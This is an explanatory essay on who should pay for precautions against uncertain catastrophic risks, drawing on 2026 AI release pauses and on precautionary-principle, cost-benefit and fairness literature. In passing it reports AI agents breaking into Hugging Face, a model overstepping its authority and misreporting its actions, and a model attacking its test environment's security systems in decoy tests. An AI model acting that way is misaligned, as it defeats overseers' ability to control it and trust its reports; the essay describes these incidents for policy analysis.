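# Who should pay for precautions against credible but uncertain catastrophic risks

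## What are precautionary costs, and why is it hard to decide who pays them?

A precautionary cost is the money, time, benefits or freedom of action that people give up to reduce a possible harm before they know whether it would occur. A town bears one when it builds a flood wall, and an airline bears one when it grounds its planes over a fault its engineers cannot yet explain. Deciding who should bear these costs is an old problem in environmental and technology policy. It has become pressing in artificial intelligence, where a few companies are building systems that some of their own leaders think could cause a catastrophe, while other companies and many politicians think the danger is not real.

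In August 2026 OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, an unreleased model. Astra's test results were so strong that the company could not rule out what its safety policy calls a Critical level of skill at cyberattack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also voluntarily told the US government of the delay, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the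 model did reach the Critical threshold. It planned to release Astra but at first give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

The evidence behind a precaution can be weaker or stronger than that. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held back some releases and delayed the start of its next training run from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six weeks a proactive step and not a response to a particular risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI had stronger evidence in September when it shelved a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its tests had caught the model overstepping its authority and, in some cases, misreporting what it had done, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over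 safety concerns*. OpenAI knew of a fault and was unsure only what harm would follow. Both companies were responding to a credible but uncertain risk, meaning a danger that informed people have reasons to take seriously but whose probability is unknown or disputed.

### Who bears the cost of a delay

A company's owners are the obvious payers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Astra was only part of the reason. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI was rebuilding its training and testing systems.

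Some costs continue after the delay ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says the filters that block help with biological weapons make up close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models, which reduces the company's margins.

A delay may also let competitors gain customers and a technical lead, according to Inc. Russia's summary of an Axios investigation of the AI companies. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. One price movement is weak evidence about eventual sales, but it does count against assuming that every week of caution hurts shareholders.

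Precautions take staff time away from other work. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. At OpenAI, many research jobs had to wait while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

Customers wait for the model and then get a more restricted version. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including by people who defend computer systems. Defenders still face attackers while they lack the best tool, so the precautionary costs include a security risk.

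Patients may have the most to lose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the forecast is far too high, so is any estimate of patients' losses based on it. The loss is hard to measure in any case, because a model is only the first step toward a treatment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process. A six-week delay is short by comparison, but if every later step waits on the one before, the treatment still arrives six weeks late, and some patients, whom nobody can identify in advance, will die during those weeks.

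Voluntary self-restraint is a precaution that an actor takes at its own expense when no law requires it, and rivals can profit by picking up its customers. A binding rule is a legal duty that applies to everyone within its scope, whatever they believe about the risk, so rivals pay too. Some of those rivals will be sceptical actors: people, companies or governments that would bear part of a precaution's cost and think the risk is unreal or too small to justify it.

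Lawmakers can narrow a rule to spare some of these actors. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. However, Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from higher compliance costs.

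A company's own safety policy counts as voluntary self-restraint even when its wording is strict, because the company can rewrite it. The restraint is voluntary only for the company, since its customers, the defenders and the patients bear part of the cost without having agreed to it.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Insurers can divide the cost of house fires fairly easily because they know the odds from decades of records. If fire destroys one house in a thousand each year and rebuilding costs $300,000, the expected loss per house is 0.001 × $300,000, or $300. Each owner should pay roughly that much into the pool, before the insurer's expenses. Economists often reserve the word "risk" for cases like this one, where the probabilities are known, and use "uncertainty" where they are not, a distinction they trace to Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). In everyday speech "risk"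 covers both, as it does in the phrase "credible but uncertain risk".

A catastrophe caused by AI has no comparable record behind it. People who follow the subject offer numbers, but these are personal judgements. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be as little as one to two years away. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, put the chance of such AI arriving by the end of 2027 between 1% and 10%. These estimates cover only when the technology might arrive. Amodei also writes of "a measurable probability" that it would turn against human wishes, but he gives no figure.

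People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe will also disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents, pursuing aims that nobody had given them, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the loss would be $200 billion and a $500 million precaution would certainly prevent it, someone who puts the probability at 1 in 100 expects to lose $2 billion without the precaution and will think it cheap. Someone who puts the probability at 1 in 100,000 expects to lose $2 million and will think the precaution costs 250 times what it is worth. These probabilities are invented, but no existing record would show either person to be wrong.

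Precautions also change the probability of disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI development has no fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully developers build their systems and how societies govern them. A handful of AI companies might change the odds for everyone, whereas one careless homeowner hardly changes the national rate of house fires. Nobody can therefore establish the probability first and then divide the cost separately.

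### A certain cost now and an invisible benefit later

Much of the cost of a delay is certain and immediate, and it falls on people who know they are bearing it and can object. The benefit, if there is one, is that a catastrophe does not happen. The people saved will never know they were in danger, so nobody can charge them for the delay.

A precaution that worked looks the same afterwards as one that nobody needed. Suppose a developer delays a model's release by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and no disaster follows the release. The developer's accounts show the same loss whether the safeguards prevented a disaster or there was never one to prevent. A shareholder who suspects a false alarm cannot prove it to get the money back, and the developer cannot prove that it saved anybody when it asks the public to contribute.

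This can wear down support for the next precaution. thezvi attributes the political turn against AI safety mainly to a coordinated effort by economic interests, but also to the passage of time. In thezvi's view, people act as if the warnings were overblown because they haven't died yet, and they treat warnings about nuclear war the same way. This is a commentator's interpretation, not a measured effect, but it is what one would expect if people judge warnings by whether disaster follows.

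Developers can gather some evidence without waiting for a disaster. After further tests, OpenAI became convinced that Astra had the dangerous ability, though the tests could not show whether anyone would have used it to do serious harm. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built decoy tests that gave a model a very hard hacking task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. A sceptic can learn more from such results than from a year without incidents. But the results come from simulations, and the company that reported them wanted to release the model.

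Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Regulators who act early have to rely partly on guesses, but if they wait, they have to deal with products and businesses that already exist.

### Amodei's argument of January 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay that Amodei published in January 2026, contains a compact recent statement of the whole problem. He makes the argument about what he calls autonomy risk, the danger that powerful AI systems act against human wishes. He denies that this outcome is inevitable, or even the default, and he also denies that it can be ruled out. Voluntary measures will not be enough in his view, because some companies neglect them and competition tempts the others to drop them. A company could cut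 its costs, for instance, by removing its filters against biological weapons. So some law is necessary, and Amodei reasons about it in roughly these steps:

1. A credible risk is reason enough for a company to accept significant costs itself. Taking voluntary measures, and encouraging other companies to do the same, is for Amodei an easy decision.
2. Regulation is different in character, because it forces costs on a wide range of other actors. Many of them do not believe that the risk is real, or that AI will become powerful enough to pose it.
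3. The sceptics may be right. Amodei thinks that they are mistaken but allows some chance that they are not.
4. Opposition and overreach can defeat the purpose. Rules for a fast-changing technology easily fix on the wrong things, as Amodei says Anthropic found with its own voluntary safety policy. Legal tests that waste time without improving safety would make safety legislation look silly and cause a backlash.
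5. Governments should therefore begin with limited rules and strengthen them as evidence comes. Amodei would start with transparency laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, partly because the disclosures would help to show how serious the danger is. If truly strong evidence emerges, the rules should be "proportionately strong".

The first step is a moral judgement about what a company should take upon itself, while the fourth is largely a prediction about politics and lawmaking. A reader could accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth. The argument deals mostly with when to impose costs on unwilling developers, and much less with how to divide those costs among developers, customers and the public.

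Frazier, who broadly welcomes Amodei's essay, advises policymakers to read it with some scepticism because Amodei has "significant skin in the game". That stake has since grown. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, a record according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It is unclear whether this interest favours light or strict rules. Light rules save Anthropic money, while rules that bind every large developer stop competitors from undercutting it by skipping precautions. Frazier warns that high compliance costs can favour established firms. thezvi makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic has used the case for narrow intervention to oppose bills that were already narrow, including SB 1047, an earlier California proposal.

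Amodei's position changed within the year. By June he thought that the risks had clearly arrived and that transparency was no longer enough, and he asked for binding rules on testing and release. He had proposed this in his fifth step for when stronger evidence came. By September he wanted the industry to slow down, although in January he had called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable.

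## When is an uncertain risk serious enough to justify a cost?

Amodei holds that a credible risk is reason enough for a company to accept significant costs, but he doesn't say how credible the risk must be or how high the costs may go. Environmental lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about how to set such a test, under the name "precautionary principle". The term covers several principles, all holding that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. In the mid-1970s, German officials based environmental policy on an early version, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle.

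The history of asbestos helps to explain the appeal of taking precautions before a risk is proven. People suspected that asbestos was harmful as early as 1906, and cancer cases among asbestos workers came to light in the 1930s and 1940s, but the European Union did not ban it completely until 1998–9. By the 1960s, scientists thought it likely, though not proven, that asbestos caused the cancer mesothelioma. In *Risk and Precaution*, the economist Alan Randall cites a Dutch estimate that precautions taken then could have saved 34,000 lives in the Netherlands alone.

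### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. They can still turn down a measure because it costs too much for what it would achieve, or because nobody has found any sign of a threat.

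A much stronger version came from 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network in January 1998. In their statement, published in the network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They set no minimum for the harm, said nothing about cost, and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

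The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* offers a mild reading of this burden, in which the proponent has to show safety to some agreed standard before going ahead. Critics often take the burden to mean proof of absolute safety, which nobody could give. The burden also affects what people find out, because a maker who needs approval has a reason to run safety tests, while one whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise has a reason not to look for dangers.

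Randall places a third group of versions of the precautionary principle between Rio and Wingspread. In this group, plausible but uncertain harm justifies a precaution but does not require one. This matters to whoever would bear the cost, because a regulator can weigh that cost first only if the precaution is optional.

A usable version of the precautionary principle has to specify how bad the threatened damage must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what remedy should follow. When OpenAI paused work on Astra, the threatened damage was serious cyberattacks, the evidence was only that the company could not rule them out, and the remedy was the pause. If OpenAI had required proof that Astra could carry out such attacks, it would have paused weeks later or not at all. Randall argues that people should require less evidence for a remedy that is likely to teach them more about the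 threat, which favours testing and monitoring over outright bans.

### The paralysis objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Suppose a regulator must act against any threat to health. Some patients may suffer unexpected side effects if the regulator approves a new drug after short trials, and others may die waiting if it insists on long ones. The regulator would have to reject trials of any length. OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, since releasing the model could help attackers and withholding it deprived defenders of a better tool.

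Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a gain they never received, so a drug's side effects bother them more than a delay in getting a cure. They worry more about plane crashes than heat waves because crashes come to mind more easily. They also tend to believe that nature is benign, and to dwell on how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. As a result, they take a precaution against one danger without noticing the dangers it creates.

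Randall replies that the objection assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that acting is typically about as risky as not acting. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and in cases such as asbestos the risks of acting and not acting were plainly unequal. This is a good defence of the Rio version but a weaker one of the Wingspread statement, which has no threshold of severity. The Wingspread participants did ask decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action, but if they do, they will find the competing risks and still have no rule for choosing between them.

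Sunstein considers weak versions of the precautionary principle coherent but trivial, because he thinks everyone already accepts that action need not wait for absolute proof. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees that they are trivial, since opponents of regulation have often argued from the lack of proof, as the history of asbestos suggests. Steel also thinks that a government that took the weak version seriously would have to stop relying on methods that require numerical probabilities. Sunstein does accept, in *Paralyzing Principle*, that it can make sense to spend a good deal to prevent a small chance of complete disaster.

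### Narrower principles

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts precaution to cases that suit maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor rule for most choices. Suppose that option A pays either 7 or 6 and option B pays either 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin picks A, because 6 is better than 5, even if B is 99% likely to pay 15. Gardiner would therefore use the rule only when four conditions hold:

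1. People cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or know them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

These conditions prevent paralysis when only one option could end in disaster. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where people accept a bearable loss, the premium, to avoid ruin. Advanced AI fits the conditions less well. The probabilities are unreliable, but anyone who expects AI to cure most major diseases, as Amodei does, cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. Delay could also have an unacceptable outcome if a less careful developer pulled ahead. A developer and a sceptic could therefore agree on Gardiner's test but disagree about whether AI meets it.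 Gardiner thinks people disagree about climate change in the same way.

People who agree to avoid the worst outcome may also disagree about which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson valued the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

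| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin people should do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the iron is −17. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what people got and the best they could have got. If people do nothing, their largest possible regret is 7, which occurs when the iron would have saved the lake. If they add the iron, it is 5, which occurs when the iron makes no difference, so under this rule they should add it. An AI safeguard that might fail has the same structure, because the worst outcome is to pay for it and suffer the catastrophe anyway. Applied strictly, maximin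 can therefore count against any costly precaution that might not work.

Steel's solution is proportionality, which he defines as consistency and efficiency. A version of the principle is consistent if it does not also count against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. To apply the principle, regulators choose a safety target and then find the lowest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. If a merely imaginable harm were enough, they would have to forbid both releasing Astra and withholding it. They would then raise the standard until the evidence supported one course and not the other. This answers the paralysis objection, but it only identifies the least costly adequate precaution. It does not answer a sceptic who thinks the safety target itself is too strict.

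In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends a precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes. He supports precautions against worst-case scenarios for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits are distant. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities, so ordinary methods do not apply.

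Sunstein (2020) later set out the limits of that rule more closely in *Maximin*, calling it generally terrible for regulation but attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis might favour eliminating them anyway. Another is that regulators cannot assign probabilities at all. Sunstein adds that a new technology may also offer a small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit, which regulators will miss if they attend only to catastrophe. For AI, the argument therefore returns to comparing the possible catastrophes with the possible benefits.

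### The break-even calculation

Cost-benefit analysis makes that comparison in money. The break-even probability is the probability of catastrophe above which a precaution's expected benefit exceeds its cost. Let *C* be the precaution's yearly cost, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, *p* the yearly probability of the catastrophe without the precaution, and *r* the fraction by which the precaution reduces that probability. The expected yearly benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*. It equals the cost when

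*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth. Then *r* × *L* is $1 trillion, and the break-even probability is $2 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 0.2% (1 in 500) a year.

Someone who believes the probability is 1% expects the precaution to lower it to 0.9%, a benefit worth $10 billion a year, or five times the cost. Someone who believes it is 0.01% expects a benefit of $0.1 billion a year, a twentieth of the cost. Both have reasoned correctly from their beliefs, and they can want opposite policies even if they share the same values and the same aversion to disaster.

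They may also disagree about *r*. If the precaution cut the chance by only a hundredth, the break-even probability would rise to 2%, and the person who puts the danger at 1% would now oppose it. A developer can therefore take the risk seriously and still object to a particular safety rule.

Lawmakers do not always need to know the probability. If every serious estimate is above 0.2%, the precaution is worth its cost whichever estimate is right, and if every one is below 0.2%, it is not. Disagreement affects the decision only when some estimates are above 0.2% and others are below, and lawmakers then need a way to combine them.

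The figure for the loss is also a judgement. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, explains how American agencies put a price on deaths. If workers typically receive an extra $600 a year for facing a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, the agencies divide $600 by 1/10,000 and get $6 million as the value of a statistical life. The Environmental Protection Agency used about $6.1 million at the time. At that value, a catastrophe that killed 1.6 million people would be a loss of roughly $10 trillion.

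Agencies also discount future losses. At the 7% annual rate that Sunstein reports, $1,000 in twenty years is worth about $260 today. If this year's precaution protects against a $10 trillion catastrophe twenty years from now, the discounted loss is $2.6 trillion and the break-even probability rises from 0.2% to about 0.77%. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, whose book Sunstein reviews, object that lives are not like money, because nobody can put them in a bank to earn interest. They also object that the method ignores who benefits and who bears the costs. In the example, the break-even probability is the same whether developers, customers or taxpayers pay the $2 billion.

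The basic formula also treats a one-off catastrophe like any other bet, but there are good reasons to be more cautious. Randall points out that people willingly pay more for insurance than their expected loss, because a large enough loss would ruin their future prospects. A government can absorb its losses and come out even on average if they are small relative to its resources and happen at different times. Some economists therefore think governments should not pay extra to avoid risk, but this reasoning fails for a catastrophe that hits everyone at once, because nobody is left to share the loss. If a society counted each dollar lost in a catastrophe as three, the break-even probability in the example would fall to about 0.07%.

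The risk of irreversible harm is a further reason to accept the cost of a precaution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when people expect to learn more later, they should place extra value on options they can still reverse. Felling a rainforest rules out every other use of it, whereas waiting a year leaves the option of felling it then. Similarly, an AI developer that holds back a model can release it later, but it cannot recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The argument does not always favour delay, because the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment are also irreversible.

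### When the stakes have no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this kind of calculation can fail completely. His dismal theorem concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of an outcome falls slowly as outcomes get worse.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion, and so on, with each loss ten times larger and ten times less likely than the last. Each step adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows as long as the steps continue. If each loss were still ten times larger but a hundred times less likely than the last, the steps would add $10 billion, $1 billion, $0.1 billion and so on, and the total would stay below $11.2 billion. People are most likely to have evidence about the $1 trillion loss, which has the same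 probability in both distributions.

Weitzman's argument concerns losses of welfare, since the number of dollars people can lose is limited. He assumed that losing a given amount hurts more the less people have left, without limit as they approach having nothing. He also argued that people should use a fat-tailed probability distribution, because limited data cannot show how quickly outcomes become rarer as they get more extreme. Together, these assumptions make the expected loss infinite, which implies that people today should give up almost everything for a little more safety. Weitzman did not recommend this. He concluded that how much to give up depends on how bad the worst outcome can be, which the data cannot settle, and that analysts should be less confident in precise results.

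William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He agreed that the choice of distribution matters greatly but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are so averse to the worst outcome that they would pay any amount to remove even a minute chance of it. Real societies, by contrast, live with small risks such as asteroid strikes and spend only limited sums on watching for them. If the harm from the worst outcome is finite, however terrible, the calculation again gives a finite answer.

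An expected-value calculation can give an absurd answer even when that answer is finite. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him an enormous benefit in return. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can increase the promised benefit until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. The break-even formula has the same weakness. Multiplying the possible loss by a million divides the break-even probability by a million, so any precaution passes if the claimed loss is large enough.

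Asking how much a precaution would reduce the risk (*r*) is a better test than ignoring probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a billion. The threshold is arbitrary, and people can divide almost any danger into parts that each fall below it. If a threat is merely conceivable, nobody has grounds for thinking that a given precaution would make it less likely rather than more likely. Stopping an AI project, for example, might prevent a disaster, or it might prevent the discovery that would have averted one. Without evidence about how the harm would come about, *r* could as easily be negative as positive, so a larger potential loss raises the stakes without showing whether the precaution would help.

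### What makes a risk credible

David Resnik, a philosopher who defends a moderate precautionary principle, argues that people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. He judges plausibility by the scientific arguments for a hypothesis: whether it is coherent, explains what people have observed, and has analogies or precedents. A threat can be plausible and still very unlikely. Resnik's standard rules out the mugger's threat, which has no mechanism or precedent, without requiring the kind of proof that came late for asbestos.

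By this standard, some AI dangers are clearly credible. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and the company concluded from its tests that Astra could carry out dangerous cyberattacks. A large cyberattack by AI agents would be a bigger version of something that has happened. Human extinction has no such precedent, and the case for it requires more steps. Developers would have to build systems far more capable than today's, those systems would have to pursue aims that nobody intended, and people would have to fail to stop them. Recent incidents, including those in which agents exceeded their authority, support parts of this argument but give little idea of how likely all three steps are to happen.

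People may face kinds of harm that nobody has identified. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein distinguishes this ignorance from uncertainty about probabilities. Formulas do not help much with ignorance, but monitoring and the ability to reverse a decision may.

For outcomes that people can describe, researchers have asked experts to estimate the probabilities. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), specialists in AI risk debated the question for months with "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting shorter-term events. The median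 estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Amodei told an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of AI going very badly.

These figures are less comparable than they look because extinction is a much narrower outcome than things going very badly, and some of the questions had no deadline. The survey and the tournament also took place in 2022 and 2023, well before the systems and incidents of 2026.

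Some researchers doubt that such numbers measure anything. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), point out that forecasters normally get probabilities from a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and neither exists for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters who do well on elections and wars may not do well on extinction, because those forecasts seldom test whether someone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Experts in building AI are not necessarily experts in forecasting its effects. Researchers who worry about AI may also be more likely to specialise in it and to answer surveys about it.

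The wording of a question can change the answer too. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by an inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, even though the outcome cannot be more likely from this one cause than from all AI causes combined. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public. People who answered in percentages typically put the chance of extinction from AI at a few per cent, while those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very rare events, typically put it at less than one in ten million.

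The superforecasters, the specialists and Amodei could all support a precaution that cost $2 billion a year, despite their very different estimates, if they believed it would cut the risk by a tenth. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38%, the lowest estimate, comes to about 0.005% a year. Cutting this by a tenth would lower each person's yearly chance of dying by about 1 in 200,000. At $6.1 million for a statistical life, that is worth about $30 a person each year, while the precaution would cost each of the world's eight billion people 25 cents. The $6.1 million reflects American incomes, but the precaution would still be worth its cost at a hundredth of that value.

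Someone who puts the chance at less than one in ten million by 2100 would value the same precaution at less than a tenth of a cent per person and reject it. Someone who accepted the superforecasters' estimate would also reject it if they thought it cut the risk by less than about one part in 1,200. Developers can test a precaution's effect more easily than the size of the risk, because they can measure how often a safeguard stops a dangerous action in trials.

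## Which principles say who should pay?

The break-even probability of a precaution is the same whoever pays for it, so a government that has decided to act still needs a principle for dividing the cost. Many governments start from the polluter-pays principle, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted in its *Recommendation of the Council on Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects* (1972). Under this principle, polluters pay for the pollution controls that public authorities decide on. If a government requires a paper mill to filter its waste water, the mill pays for the filter, rather than taxpayers or the fishermen downstream.

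The OECD's reasons were mainly economic. If the price of paper leaves out the damage to the river, people buy more paper than they would if the price included it. And if one country subsidises its mills' filters, its paper undercuts paper from countries that don't. The OECD therefore opposed subsidies that would significantly distort trade, though it allowed exceptions, particularly during transitional periods. It later applied the principle to the operators of hazardous installations, where an accident may never happen.

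### Fairness between rich and poor

In *Global environment and international inequality*, the philosopher Henry Shue considers the "polluter pays" principle weak because it covers only future pollution. He proposes three principles of fairness for dividing environmental costs between rich and poor countries.

The first principle concerns the past. If someone has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent, those others may demand that the offender carry extra burdens, at least large enough to cancel the advantage. Shue applies this to the countries that grew rich by industrialising while everyone suffered the damage to the atmosphere. To the objection that the early factory owners could not have known what carbon dioxide would do, he replies that this would make it unfair to punish them, for example with double or triple damages, but that people are commonly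 responsible for cleaning up messes they did not foresee. He argues that expecting someone else to clean up what you broke treats that person as a servant.

Under the second principle, ability to pay, the parties with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a common effort. Suppose three people earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, and nobody can survive on less than $750. If each pays a third of their income, the richest keeps $6,000 and the next keeps $2,000, but the poorest keeps only $600 and cannot survive. Critics reply that higher rates discourage richer people from earning more. Shue accepts that people need some incentive but denies that they need an unlimited one, and he thinks how much is enough depends on the facts of each case.

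The third principle is a guaranteed minimum. If there are enough resources for everyone, and some people have far more than enough, it is unfair to leave others without the essentials of a decent life. So people who lack those essentials should not bear even the costs of their own cooperation. Shue compares a poor country asked to help with global warming to a starving man whose neighbour wants him to stop looking for food and mend a leaking roof.

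Shue concluded from each of the three principles that the wealthy industrialised states should initially bear the costs. The principles lead to the same conclusion in this case because the same countries caused most of the damage, profited from it and can afford to deal with it. When poor people create a danger, the polluter-pays and ability-to-pay principles assign the costs to different people.

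### Stabell and Steel's order of payers

In *Precaution and fairness*, Stabell and Steel (2018) tried to settle such conflicts for precautions. They start with Risk-Initiator Pays, the principle that those who start a risky activity should pay for precautions in proportion to their contribution to the risk. This extends the polluter pays principle to people who have not polluted and may never do so. If there are strong reasons to share the cost, they extend it to other groups in a fixed order.

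| Who pays | Under what conditions |
|---|---|
| Risk initiators | By default |
| Beneficiaries of the activity | The risk initiators have a right to engage in the activity, *or* paying would harm them unjustly while others can afford the cost |
| Beneficiaries of the precaution | The beneficiaries of the activity have a right to its benefits, *and* paying would harm them unjustly while others can afford the cost |
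| Everyone else | The beneficiaries of the precaution have a right to its protection, *or* paying would harm them unjustly while others can afford the cost |

An unjust harm violates someone's rights or results from an unfair distribution or procedure. Ability to pay has no row of its own because Stabell and Steel use it as a reason for moving from one group to the next. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, so several groups may share the cost.

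The practical argument for charging risk initiators first is that it makes them consider whether the risk is worth taking and whether they could redesign the activity to avoid it. They are also often best placed to take the precaution quickly. The moral argument is that no one deserves a heavier burden than their contribution to the risk warrants. Stabell and Steel add that exposing people to danger can harm them even if no accident follows, as when a house loses value because buyers fear the chemical factory next door.

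They illustrate the default with a man who experiments with explosives in his basement as a hobby. His neighbours would benefit from proper safety equipment, but he should pay for all of it because they gain nothing from the experiments and he has no right to conduct them in a private home. A chemical company that is the largest employer in its region has a better claim to help with such costs, because many people depend on it for their living. General taxes might cover part of the cost of regulating it. The company's claim is weaker if most of the gains go to a few owners.

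Beneficiaries of the activity come before beneficiaries of the precaution for a similar reason. The chemical company can tell its neighbours that they gain from the factory, but it cannot say this to people in another country who receive only the pollution. If those people had to pay first, the company and its region could go on taking risks that were not worth the benefits. Everyone else comes last because they gain from neither the activity nor the precaution. Stabell and Steel would still ask outsiders to pay in some cases, such as when families burn dung indoors for cooking. The smoke endangers their health, but they have to cook and cannot afford a cleaner fuel.

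### Turtle fishing in Costa Rica

The first of Stabell and Steel's two case studies concerns the green turtles that nest at Tortuguero, on Costa Rica's Caribbean coast. Hunters had brought them close to extinction by the 1960s. In 1982 the government set a quota of 1,800 turtles a year, but by the late 1990s poaching had raised the total catch to many times that number. Conservation groups and some ecotourism hotels went to court, where the fisheries authority argued that no scientific evidence proved the turtles were facing extinction under its rules. In February 1999 the Constitutional Court annulled the regulation that allowed the hunt.

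The fishermen created the risk and were the main people who profited from it, so the choice was between them and the beneficiaries of the precaution. Stabell and Steel conclude that the beneficiaries should contribute, because the ban threatened the fishermen's right to a livelihood and might have pushed them into poverty, while the conservation organisations and the park service could afford to help. According to Stabell and Steel, these organisations compensated most of the fishermen. But fishermen from the port of Limón, who gained little from the tourists at Tortuguero, seem to have lost their livelihoods without compensation. Stabell and Steel think the Limón fishermen had the same claim to compensation as the others.

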